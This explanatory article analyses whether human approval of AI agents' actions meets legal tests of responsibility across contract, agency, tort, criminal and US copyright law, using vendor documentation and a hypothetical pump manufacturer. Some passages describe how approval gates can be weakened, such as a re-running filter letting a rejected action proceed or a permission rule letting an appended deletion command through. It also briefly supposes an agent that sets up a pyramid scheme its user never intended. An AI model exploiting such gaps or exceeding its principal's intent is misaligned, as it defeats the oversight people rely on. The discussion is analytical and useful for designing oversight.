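# Whether human approval of AI agent actions satisfies legal requirements of human responsibility

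## How approval steps work, and what the law asks of the approver

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, for example to run commands, send messages or place orders. Because some of these actions cost money or are hard to undo, companies often add an approval step before certain actions, where the agent stops and a person must approve or reject what it proposes. Some deployments also let the person rewrite the proposal or redirect the agent. In an approve-only deployment, the person can only approve or reject.

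Being "responsible" for an AI agent's action can mean several things in law. Copyright, patent, contract, liability, data protection and professional licensing law each have their own test of what a human must have done, so a person who clicks Approve may pass one test and fail another.

### What happens when an agent pauses

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's software, gives the example of an agent told to archive old orders and then delete them. The AI model behind the agent first prepares two tool calls, one to write an archive file and one to run a database query that deletes every order created before 1 January 2025. The software then checks each call against a list the developer wrote. Calls to some tools run at once. For the others, the software pauses the run, saves its state and shows the reviewer the tool's name, the exact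 arguments and a short description.

By the time the reviewer sees the request, the model has already made most of the choices. The user said "old", and the model interpreted that as "before 2025". The model also decided that the archive would hold only each order's number and total. The reviewer sees the results of these choices but not the alternatives. The request also does not show how many orders the query will delete. In the example, the query returns that number, 42, only after the deletion. The two requests can also arrive separately and in any order, so a reviewer could approve the deletion and reject the archive.

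The software lets a reviewer approve a call as it stands, edit its arguments, reject it or, if the tool exists to ask the user a question, type a reply. A reviewer who edits a call can change the name and content of a file but cannot switch to a different tool. The developer decides which of these answers each tool allows, and in the example allows only approval and rejection for the database query. An approve-only deployment like this can be made to allow more answers by changing one line of settings. Even under this setting, a reviewer who rejects a call can steer the agent by attaching a message such as "write to the archive folder instead". A strictly approve-only deployment also leaves out the message box.

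Developers can also filter requests so that the reviewer sees only the risky ones. LangChain warns that the filter runs again when the agent resumes, and if it then classes the call as harmless, the action goes ahead even if the reviewer rejected it. This would be a programming mistake, but the reviewer would have no way to notice it.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes nearly the same sequence for its own toolkit. The run records a pending approval instead of carrying out the action, and returns the pending items with a saved state. The application approves or rejects them, and the same run continues, either at once or much later. OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to give the approval. Its sample code, which is only a demonstration, prints "Approval required" and then immediately approves the cancellation of an order with no person involved. The record of an approval is therefore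 not enough evidence by itself that a human gave it.

Better logs do distinguish a person's approval from an automatic one. Anthropic lets companies that use its coding agent, Claude Code, export an entry for every permission decision. The entry records the time, the tool, "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision, which distinguishes a person's one-time yes from a permanent yes and from an automatic rule. Dismissing the request without answering counts as a rejection. The exact command appears only if the company has switched on detailed logging. The entry has no field for the person's reason or for how long they looked at the request. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, which covers Cowork, the company's agent for office work, lists a similar entry that always includes the user's email address. A company with such logs can prove who clicked and when, and can calculate how quickly the clicks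 came, but it would need other evidence to prove that anyone understood the request.

Ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as a file changing or a process starting, and leave staff to work out why, according to OpenAI's (2026) account of how it runs its own coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's Codex logs also include the user's prompts, the approval decisions and the results. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) makes the same criticism of the git log, the standard history of changes to a body of code. Kainan and Hershman, who both work for JFrog, a company that sells software to developers, propose a signed record that requires a field for an accountable owner but makes the field for human reviewers optional.

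### One action, a batch, a plan or a standing approval

How much one approval covers depends on the agent's settings. It can cover as little as a single action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, the agent asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

A batch shows the person several actions at once. LangChain's software batches by default, gathering every call that needs review in one turn of the model into a single list. The answers must be returned as a list in the same order. Each action still gets its own answer, but a developer could easily add an "approve all" button that approves the whole list with one click. For new agents, LangChain now recommends a separate request for each call.

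A user who approves a plan agrees to a description of the work before the agent writes the code, runs the commands, or makes any mistakes in carrying it out. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores, and writes a proposal, and in ordinary sessions it cannot edit the user's code until the user accepts that proposal. The user can accept the plan and let the agent work without routine questions, accept it but review each edit, or send the agent back to planning. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor, which an approve-only deployment would not allow.

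Standing approval is permission given once for a whole class of future actions. Claude Code offers it as "Yes, don't ask again". Anthropic's *Configure permissions* says this approval lasts until the session ends for file edits, and permanently within that project for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). OpenAI says Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. A standing approval can cover more than it appears to. Anthropic points out that a rule permitting any command that begins with "devbox run", which starts programs inside a development environment, also permits a deletion command placed after those words.

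Standing approvals also leave little record. In an ordinary terminal session, the log records the person's choice once and labels every later action under it "config". Anthropic uses the same label for actions that company policy permits and for tools that are harmless by nature, so the entry does not show which of the three reasons applied.

Claude Code's auto mode goes further than standing approval, because a second AI model reviews actions instead of a person. Users on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans usually start in this mode, while Enterprise customers and developers who pay through an API key start in Manual mode. A user who is asked to approve a single command can also turn on auto mode by choosing "Yes, and switch to auto mode". That user has approved the command and the change of mode, but it would be hard to say that they approved any of the particular actions that follow.

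### How common the arrangement is

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *Cloud Next '26* (2026) that 75% of all new code at the company was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the share for 2024 at 25%.

This is one company's count of its own new code. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes. The closest figure is a looser one from a survey by the software company Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that by October Pichai was saying the percentage had lost its relevance and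 that Google now tracks productivity and quality.

The Google figure also doesn't show what "approved" involved. An engineer may have written detailed instructions, run the tests and sent the code back twice, or only glanced at it before approving. The 75% therefore shows that human approval of machine-written work is routine at a very large company, but not how much of that work comes from approve-only deployments. The figure also concerns finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, separates reviewing the code from approving the actions an agent takes while writing it. The effects of those actions may never appear in the code. The study treats how carefully people do either as a question for evidence, and much of that evidence is still missing.

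### Five questions inside "human responsibility"

Someone who says that a human was responsible for an agent's output may be answering any of these questions:

1. Who authored the work? This belongs to copyright law, and the answer settles whether anyone can stop others from copying it.
2. Who invented the thing? Patent law needs a human inventor before it will grant a monopoly on an invention.
3. Who made the decision? Data protection law, AI law and the rules that reserve certain decisions to an official or a licensed professional all turn on this.
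4. Whom does the act bind? Contract law and agency law (the law of acting on another's behalf) decide whether a company must honour an order placed in its name.
5. Who is liable for harm? Here the issue is who pays when the act injures someone.

The law firm Baker McKenzie, in a 2026 overview of US law on AI agents, takes up all of these except the question of who made the decision, and its answers differ from one question to the next. The firm expects courts and regulators generally to hold the people and companies behind an agent responsible for what it does. But it warns that code an agent writes from high-level instructions may contain no human-authored expression for copyright to protect, and that merely accepting an agent's output will not make anyone an inventor. A company could therefore be responsible for a program's faults without having a copyright to stop a rival from copying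 it.

Authorship and inventorship confer rights, whereas being bound and being liable are burdens, and a legal system may well want more from a person who claims a right than from one who tries to escape a burden. The difference also affects how people describe the same approval click. A company has good reason to call the click a creative choice when it wants a copyright, and a formality when the click has committed it to an order it doesn't want. The question of who made a decision doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the answer often matters most to someone else, such as the person turned down. The right or burden often falls to the employer rather than to the employee who clicks.

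Opinions differ on the legal effect of bare approval. One view is that whoever approves an act is responsible for it, including any resulting contract or bill. In US copyright law, the leading view is that accepting a finished work does not make someone its author, though others argue that choosing and rejecting can be a form of authorship. Patent lawyers distinguish between conceiving an invention and recognising a good one. In data protection law, the usual position is that a review counts only if it is real and the reviewer could have changed the result. For certain acts, the law requires the judgement of a named official or professional, even if someone else has approved. Some writers think approval is the wrong test, because what matters is how a company built the whole arrangement and whether anyone there understands what it does.

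### The pump manufacturer

The following hypothetical case puts these questions to one person in a single working day. An employee of a pump manufacturer sits at a screen with two buttons, Approve and Reject. The employee cannot edit a proposal, attach a comment or give the agent instructions. Over an eight-hour day the agent sends 960 proposals, which is one every 30 seconds with no allowance for lunch. Five of them are:

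- a change of 400 lines to the company's code, which the employee would have to read at more than 13 lines a second to finish in time;
- a purchase order with one zero too many;
- the rejection of a job applicant;
- a design for a new valve;
- a structural drawing that needs an engineer's seal.

The employee approves all five. The log shows the employee's name, five times of day, and the word "accept" five times.

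## The view that approving an act makes it yours: contracts, agency and liability

The agent wrote the purchase order with the extra zero, but the order would not have gone out if the pump manufacturer's employee had pressed Reject. On one view, the employee is responsible because they made the final choice, and anyone who doesn't want an act to be theirs can decline to approve it. On this view, if the employee spent only a few seconds on the order, that is a problem for the employee or the company, and the supplier shouldn't have to care.

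Commercial law generally holds the company responsible for the order, but for reasons that have little to do with approval. In many cases the company would be responsible even if nobody had looked at the order.

### The start button

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, gives a philosophical version of the view using a fully automated car factory, where a person's only job is to press a start button before each production cycle. In a normal cycle, the robots build the car as designed, and Calderonio thinks it reasonable to hold the person responsible for the car. In another cycle, a part is missing, and the robots improvise a substitute instead of stopping. The finished car works but differs from the design. Calderonio concedes that putting the whole responsibility on the person "may be too much" in this case, since the person could neither foresee nor control the change. He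 still denies that any responsibility passes to the robots, because they only ran a program that somebody started.

Calderonio answers the objection that people also respond to triggers by arguing that someone whose alarm goes off can stay in bed, and would do something sooner or later without an alarm, whereas software does nothing until somebody activates it and cannot refuse. He also rejects the suggestion that users delegate tasks to AI, because delegation normally moves responsibility to someone who could accept the task, and a program can't accept anything. On his account, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon can therefore still be blamed if it kills the wrong person, because the commander chose to activate it knowing that a system acting by itself may make mistakes, and that choice was the last act of human will that contributed to the death.

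The argument looks even stronger for an approver. The person in the factory starts a long process without seeing what it will do, while the approver sees one particular act and can stop it.

However, the employee's choice wasn't the last one. A clerk at the supplier may have accepted the order afterwards, and the contract would have depended on that choice too. Nobody would say that the clerk is responsible for the extra zero. Earlier choices were also necessary, including the manager's decision to buy the agent. The employee presumably stands out because checking orders was their job. That depends on how the company divides its work, and it would be true wherever the button came in the process.

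Foreseeing that a system will make some mistake is also different from foreseeing this particular one. Calderonio's commander took a known risk, and we can blame the commander for that, but taking a risk is a different wrong from killing the victim on purpose. Calderonio's argument gives a good reason to keep looking for a responsible human, but it doesn't settle which human that is or what exactly they are responsible for.

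### Signing without reading

Courts have long held people to documents they signed without reading. In the English case of *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner bought a cigarette machine on an order form whose small print excluded the seller's usual obligations. The machine didn't work. She had not read the small print, but the court held her to it, because she had signed the form and nobody had tricked her into doing so. American lawyers call this the duty to read. It is an odd sort of duty, since nobody can sue you for failing to read; you simply lose the excuse that you didn't. (Lawyers who sign court filings have stricter duties of their own.)

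Under US electronic-transactions law, a click can be a signature if the person clicking intends to sign. A shopper who clicks "I agree" at the end of an online purchase normally has that intention. An employee who clicks Approve under the words "purchase order" would struggle to deny that they meant to place one.

The duty to read mainly protects the other party to a contract. A supplier can't see whether the buyer studied an order for an hour or a second, and no supplier could safely ship anything if the contract's existence depended on that. This is a good reason to hold the manufacturer to its purchase order, but a much weaker reason to call the employee the author of the 400 lines of code, because nobody has relied on the employee's approval.

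### Why an AI agent is not an "agent"

The software does not seem to be the company's agent in the legal sense, as a buyer or a sales representative would be, because agency requires an agreement between two people. The usual US reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law that courts often follow. Under its definition, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains, the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so.

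An approve-only deployment fits agency law's control requirement well, since the company can veto every act, but it fails the consent requirement because software can't agree to serve anyone. Software also isn't a legal person that could owe duties or pay damages. The Restatement therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) takes the same position in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

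Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* points out that an employer's liability for an employee's wrongs (vicarious liability) requires an employee who did something wrong. The doctrine therefore does not apply if an AI system acts with no human involved at the moment of harm, and the firm suggests compulsory insurance or a compensation fund instead.

This is a fair point about vicarious liability, but it doesn't carry over to contracts. A company is bound by an order it sends by fax even though the fax machine isn't its agent. The approval step also puts a human back at the moment of harm, so if an employee carelessly approves something dangerous in the course of the job, the employer is liable for that carelessness in the ordinary way. Here, unusually, the approval adds a basis for liability that the company's use of the software alone would not have supplied.

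Lawyers still borrow ideas from agency law to work out what a user permitted. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a command or a setting could show express authority, and that a user who has repeatedly let the agent do a kind of task without stepping in may have given implied authority. On that reasoning, a standing approval would be strong evidence of authority. The firm also discusses *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, was acting as an agent of the employers who used its software. Workday can be an agent because it is a company, but the case does not make its software one.

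### Contracts that nobody approved

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two parties' "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person's review, can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The intention needed for a contract comes from the people who programmed and used the machine. If a company sets its computer to reorder parts whenever stock runs low, each order is the company's own, as if an employee had typed it.

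The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more cautious. According to Baker McKenzie, it bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person who would be bound. The act leaves courts to decide when that condition is met. It also defines an electronic agent as one that works "without review or action by an individual" at the time, so an agent that stops for approval seems to fall outside the definition for that action. This wouldn't help the pump manufacturer, because if the employee's click counts as review, then a person placed the order by computer and ordinary contract law applies.

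UNCITRAL's model law avoids this puzzle. It covers any computer system capable of acting without *necessary* human review, and the drafters chose that word so that human oversight alone would not exclude a system. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act something is, that procedure governs. Otherwise the act belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, a court could look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The person need not have known about the individual operation, and a surprising result is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but this one shows that a body drafting rules specifically for automated contracts was willing to attribute acts to a person without requiring anyone to approve them.

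If a company must honour an order that nobody saw, approval can't be what makes the order binding. Approval may still be useful as evidence, and the parties can agree to make it essential. For example, if a manufacturer and a supplier agree that no order counts until a named buyer confirms it, an unconfirmed order would not bind the manufacturer. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting standard terms for businesses that contract through automated systems, though the European Law Institute has not yet adopted them.

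In UNCITRAL's guide, attribution means identifying the person behind an output. Other rules determine the consequences, including whether that person must pay for any harm. The guide adds that authorship and inventorship can raise further questions, for example about creativity.

### Approving before the act and after it

A person who clicks Approve gives the agent permission before it acts, which lawyers call actual authority. People sometimes say that the person "ratifies" the act, but this is usually the wrong word, because ratification means accepting as one's own an act that has already been done without authority.

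Ratification would apply if the agent had sent the order without permission and the company found out later. Frankfurt Kurnit says the rule covers someone who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act. A company that discovers 5,000 unwanted seals in its warehouse and starts fitting them to pumps has probably accepted the purchase. The doctrine assumes that another person acted on the company's behalf, so a court might instead find that the company agreed to buy the seals by using them. The company would owe the money in either case.

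The timing matters because of the word "knowingly". Under the Restatement, a ratification does not bind someone who did not know the material facts and did not realize it. Suppose the agent sends the order on its own, and that evening a manager ticks "OK" beside a summary that names the supplier but omits the quantity. If the manager reasonably took the summary to be complete, the tick is not a binding ratification. But a manager who ticks hundreds of lines a day without opening any of them knows there are details he hasn't seen, and the Restatement allows a court to find that he chose to take that risk.

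So an unread approval may bind the company more firmly if it is given before the act than after it. I think this counterintuitive result is defensible, because someone who approves in advance can still prevent the act but instead allows it to go ahead, and others will rely on it.

The click also doesn't confer actual authority if the employee may only approve orders up to $10,000 and this one is for $40,000. The supplier could still argue apparent authority, which depends on whether the company's own conduct made the order look authorised. The supplier's case would be much stronger if the company had paid similar orders from the same account for years.

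A user also cannot authorise the use of what belongs to someone else. On 9 March 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal court in California ordered a preliminary halt to a shopping agent that logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the court found the agent probably broke computer-access laws because it acted "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The order was on hold pending an appeal in mid-2026, according to Baker McKenzie. If the court's reasoning survives, the agent's access would be unlawful even if the customer approved every step of a purchase.

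### The order with the extra zero

Suppose the manufacturer needs 500 seals, but the employee approves an order that the screen correctly shows as 5,000, and the supplier accepts. The contract is with the manufacturer, because an employee who openly buys on an employer's behalf does not normally become a party to the deal. "Approving an act makes it yours" is therefore misleading even in the easiest case, because the employee's approval makes the order the manufacturer's. Whether the employee has to answer to the manufacturer depends on their employment relationship.

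The manufacturer's best argument for undoing the contract is mistake, because proving that nobody read the order won't release it. Under US contract law, a party that alone was mistaken can sometimes undo the contract if the mistake was basic and costly and the other side had reason to know of it. If the manufacturer has ordered 500 seals every month for six years, and the supplier's sales manager noticed the jump and rushed the shipment out before anyone could correct it, the manufacturer has a good case. If its orders vary between 400 and 6,000, the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake, and the manufacturer will probably have to pay for the seals or negotiate a cancellation.

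Carelessness alone doesn't usually rule out this argument. But a party can bear the risk of a mistake if it knew its information was limited and went ahead anyway. A supplier's lawyer would surely ask how long the employee looked at the order, and a log with 960 approvals in one day could hurt the manufacturer's case.

UNCITRAL's model law includes an optional rule for cases like this. The supplier could not rely on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it. If there had been no approval step, the manufacturer could at least argue that it could not reasonably have expected a tenfold error by its software. That argument is harder to make when the number was on its own employee's screen, so the failed approval step has made the mistake harder to undo.

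Under US electronic-transactions law, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system can sometimes cancel the result, but only if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. A confirmation screen is such a chance, so a shopper who clicks past it loses this protection and has to rely on the general law of mistake.

### Who pays when the act causes harm

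The best-known case on the subject involved no human approval. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight. It argued that he should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy, and that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

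British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments in 2024. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether the words came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Moffatt received a little over 800 Canadian dollars in total, including 650.88 in damages.

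*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other private-law scholars, called its analysis rather superficial, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as a modest step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. It is still useful here because the tribunal took two steps that are easy to confuse. It treated the chatbot's words as the airline's, even though nobody at Air Canada had approved them, and then asked whether the airline had been careless. A working approval step might have affected the answer to that second question.

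California has since ruled out Air Canada's bolder argument by statute. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend a claim by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no case in which that defence had succeeded, so the law probably changes little in practice.

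Business groups worried that the bill would also keep out legitimate evidence about how the AI had behaved. The final text still lets a defendant raise other defences, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault. The person suing still has to prove the whole claim. For negligence, this means showing that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage.

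Suppose the 400-line code change makes a pump overheat and burn a technician in California. The manufacturer can't argue in its defense that the AI did it, whether or not anyone approved the code. It can still argue that a faulty valve caused the accident, that nobody could have foreseen the failure, or that the technician's employer had removed a safety guard.

The click shows that an employee had the code on screen and let it through, which may weaken the claim that the failure was unforeseeable. It doesn't prove that the employee was careless, because negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done, and no reasonable person could check 400 lines of code in 30 seconds. A reasonable person might have pressed Reject, but an employee who rejected everything that needed more than 30 seconds would soon lose the job. The stronger claim is against the company for sending the work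 through so fast, and it doesn't require blaming an employee who had little real control.

Frankfurt Kurnit expects injured people to argue that an agent was defectively designed if it did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. This gives companies a reason to install approval steps, though a bad approval step could presumably be used against them. The firm also expects software vendors to make human oversight a condition of their contracts. A vendor could then blame a customer who skipped the checks, although their contract would not bind the injured technician.

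### Crimes

The view that approval is enough is hardest to defend in criminal law, because most serious crimes require intent or knowledge. Suppose one of the day's 960 proposals is a $20,000 payment to a "consultant" who is a government official taking a bribe. The employee sees a name, an amount and an invoice number, and approves. The employee made the last choice, and the payment would not have gone out without it, but if the employee had no idea it was a bribe, they did not knowingly pay one.

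*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses a similar problem, mainly under English law, in which AI agents hire people online to carry out parts of a crime, such as renting a van or buying fertiliser. Someone who does such a job without knowing its purpose is an "innocent agent" and not guilty. Krook cites an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted only the husband of murder. Krook reasons similarly that a user who tells an AI agent to make money, and later finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme, is not guilty of the crime because they did not intend it.

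Unlike these people, an approver is there only to look. That might make an approver's ignorance more blameworthy, but it still isn't knowledge. The exception is wilful ignorance. Krook suggests that a hired helper who suspects a crime and adopts a "don't ask questions" approach may have the necessary guilty mind. By analogy, an employee who had noticed three odd payments to the same consultant and deliberately left the fourth invoice unopened would be at real risk of conviction. An employee who opened no invoices because there was never time would have a much better defence. The log would show the same "accept" for both, so a prosecutor would need other evidence, such as messages to a colleague.

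Krook thinks the present rules let too many people escape liability, because there may be nobody to convict when an agent commits a crime that its user did not intend. He proposes strict liability for users and hired helpers where the risk is common knowledge, so that prosecutors would no longer have to prove intent. If legislators extended that idea to approvers, an employee could be guilty of a crime for approving a payment in good faith. That would put a heavy burden on someone who has 30 seconds to choose between two buttons, and it would bring criminal law closer to Calderonio's view of the commander.

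## The view that accepting a work does not make you its author: creative control in US copyright

The pump manufacturer must honour its purchase order even if nobody read it, but may not own its code. Suppose a rival gets hold of the 400 lines the employee approved and installs them in its own pumps. The manufacturer can sue for copyright infringement only if those lines have a human author. On the leading US view, the employee is not the author, because the employee only accepted lines the agent had already written.

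An author owns the copyright in a work as soon as the work exists, without filing anything. But American authors generally have to register with the U.S. Copyright Office before they can sue. The Office is therefore often the first to decide whether something made with AI has an author, though the courts can overrule it.

### Ideas and expression

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. Suppose a programmer has the idea that a pump should slow down when its motor reaches 90 degrees and stop at 110. Copyright lets competitors write their own programs that do the same, but they can't copy her text, including how she divided the task into parts and what she wrote in the comments. Even some of that text may be free to use, because the Copyright Act excludes procedures and methods of operation from protection.

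The expression also has to be original, which means that the author made it independently and with at least a little creativity. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the Supreme Court said that very little creativity is needed but that hard work can't replace it. Someone who spends a year putting a town's phone numbers in alphabetical order therefore gets no copyright in the list.

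Anyone who claims to be an author therefore has to show that they determined the work's expression, which the Copyright Office calls creative control. Having the idea or spending hours on the work is not enough.

### The photographer and the sculptor

The U.S. Copyright Office's main report on AI and authorship, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), cites *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the photographer Napoleon Sarony sued a lithography company for copying his portrait of Oscar Wilde. The company argued that the photograph had no author because a machine had produced it. The Supreme Court defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin" and held that Sarony was the author because he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. The Court did not list pressing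 the shutter among the things that made him the author.

The decision doesn't protect everything in every photograph. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, explained in *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008) that a photographer has a copyright to the extent that the picture reflects decisions about things like pose, background and lighting.

Christine Haight Farley, a law professor, has written that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and work the camera. If so, he may partly have been approving other people's arrangements. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief against an artist who had used AI, government lawyers call this irrelevant because the Court did not consider any such help. That seems right as a reading of the case, since the judges accepted that Sarony had made the choices himself and upheld his copyright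 on that basis.

The other leading case is *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), or *CCNV*. A charity for homeless people had the idea for a sculpture and asked James Earl Reid to make it, and they later disputed the copyright. The Supreme Court said that the author is generally the party who "actually creates the work", meaning the person who turns an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. Reid was an author because he had sketched the design and carried it out. The Court left open whether the charity had contributed enough to be a joint author, so the case does not rule out joint authorship by a client.

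Lower courts have since considered clients who contributed more than an idea. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told a team of programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort the data. She wrote no code and understood no programming language, and the court held that she was not an author. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and later approved the finished drawings, and the court held that he was not an author either. Of the older cases, this one most resembles an approval step, though the builder contributed a sketch as well as his approval.

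A person can be an author without doing the physical work. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man assembled a set of maps and had a printing firm combine them. The court held that he could be the author because he had directed the job in specific detail and the printer had not changed the substance. The helper's part must be "rote or mechanical transcription". A manager who dictates a letter word for word is its author even if an assistant types it, but a manager who says "write them something polite" and signs the result is not. The company that employs them both would own the copyright in either letter.

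### What *Thaler* decided

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system he called the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he applied to register a picture it had made, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming the machine as the only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed.

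The court's opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025) rests mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The Act gives certain rights to the author's widow, widower or children, and an owner who transfers a copyright must sign the transfer. These rules make little sense if the author is a machine. Judge Millett added that authorship does not depend on any single one of them. An author need not have children, and married women in nineteenth-century America were authors even when the law did not let them own their copyrights.

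The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The denial leaves the decision in place but is not an endorsement of it, and appeals courts elsewhere in the country can still disagree.

Thaler's case was unusually simple because he said he had contributed nothing creative. He told the Office that the machine had made the picture "autonomously". He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the appeals court refused to consider this because he had not raised it with the Office in time. The court also didn't decide whether the Constitution requires a human author. If it doesn't, Congress could change the rule.

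The decision therefore rules out the agent, but not the employee, as the author of the 400 lines. Millett wrote that the human author could be someone who "created, operated, or used" the AI. She acknowledged disagreement over how much of a work an AI system could contribute before its user stopped being the author, but said it had no bearing on a work for which no one claimed any human contribution.

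### Why the Copyright Office thinks prompts are not enough

The Office had tried to answer that question two months earlier, in its January 2025 report. It concluded that prompts, the instructions a user types into an AI system, do not by themselves make the user the author of the result. It limited this conclusion to the technology then generally available.

To show why, the U.S. Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with many added instructions about lighting, focus and style. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring or expression, so the system supplied them. It also added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, the cat looked very different.

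The argument doesn't depend on mistakes like the hand, which better systems make less often. A system that followed every instruction perfectly would still have to pick a breed if the user hadn't, and a picture contains thousands of details that nobody would think to mention.

Some people who commented on the Office's plans objected that artists often leave things to chance. Jackson Pollock could not say exactly where each drop of paint would land, and a photographer who leaves a camera in the woods doesn't decide when a deer will walk past. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. The Office said the photographer, too, chose the angle, the location and the exposure. On this view, authorship depends on how much the person controlled, not on whether they could predict the result.

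The Office compares the user to a client who tells an artist what to paint and leaves the artist to decide how. But a client can watch a human artist at work and give further directions, and may contribute enough to become a joint author. A user can't be a joint author with software, because software can't intend to create a joint work. A client who isn't the author can also buy the copyright from the artist, but a user has nobody to buy it from.

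Many users change a few words of their prompt and try again, sometimes hundreds of times. The Copyright Office calls this "re-rolling" the dice. Repeated attempts make a user more likely to get a result they want, but give them no more control over how the system produces it. Under *Feist*, the effort spent on those attempts doesn't make the user an author either.

The comparison works less well for a user who learns from each attempt. A die doesn't respond to what the player wants, but a user who sees an unwanted hat can ask for a picture without one and may well get it. The Office would presumably answer that this user has settled one detail and left the rest to the machine. That is a good answer after one correction, but it would be harder to defend after 200 if the system changed only what the user asked it to change each time.

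### Accepting as a creative act

Some commenters argued for what the Office calls authorship by adoption, the theory that a user exercises creative judgement in deciding to accept a result, much like a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until it looks right. If they were right, an approval click might sometimes be an act of authorship.

The U.S. Copyright Office rejected the theory that adopting AI output is enough to gain copyright in it, drawing on several of the theory's critics. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel until it lands on something the player likes. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, imagined walking into a gallery of African savanna paintings, looking for one of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance. Even if he found exactly that painting, he would not be its painter.

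Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, who wrote one of the main academic studies of the question, make a more general objection. If having an idea and recognising a picture that fits it made the gallery visitor an author, a person could turn an idea into property without working out how to express it, and the law would in effect protect ideas.

The objection is strong against someone who picks a single finished work, but weaker against someone who selects and arranges many pieces, which the Office accepts can be authorship. The Office also accepts that people own what they add themselves. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes how the artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses by hand and had an AI system turn it into a realistic image, *Rose Enigma*. The Office registered the image because the drawing was still clearly visible in it, but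 Kashtanova had to give up any claim to the lighting, shadows and realistic rendering that the system had added.

The Office left open the possibility of changing its view on prompts, since future tools might give users so much control that the system's part became mechanical, like that of the printer in *Andrien*. It also noted that progress could reduce that control, because some systems now rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it, which adds more machine choices between the user and the result.

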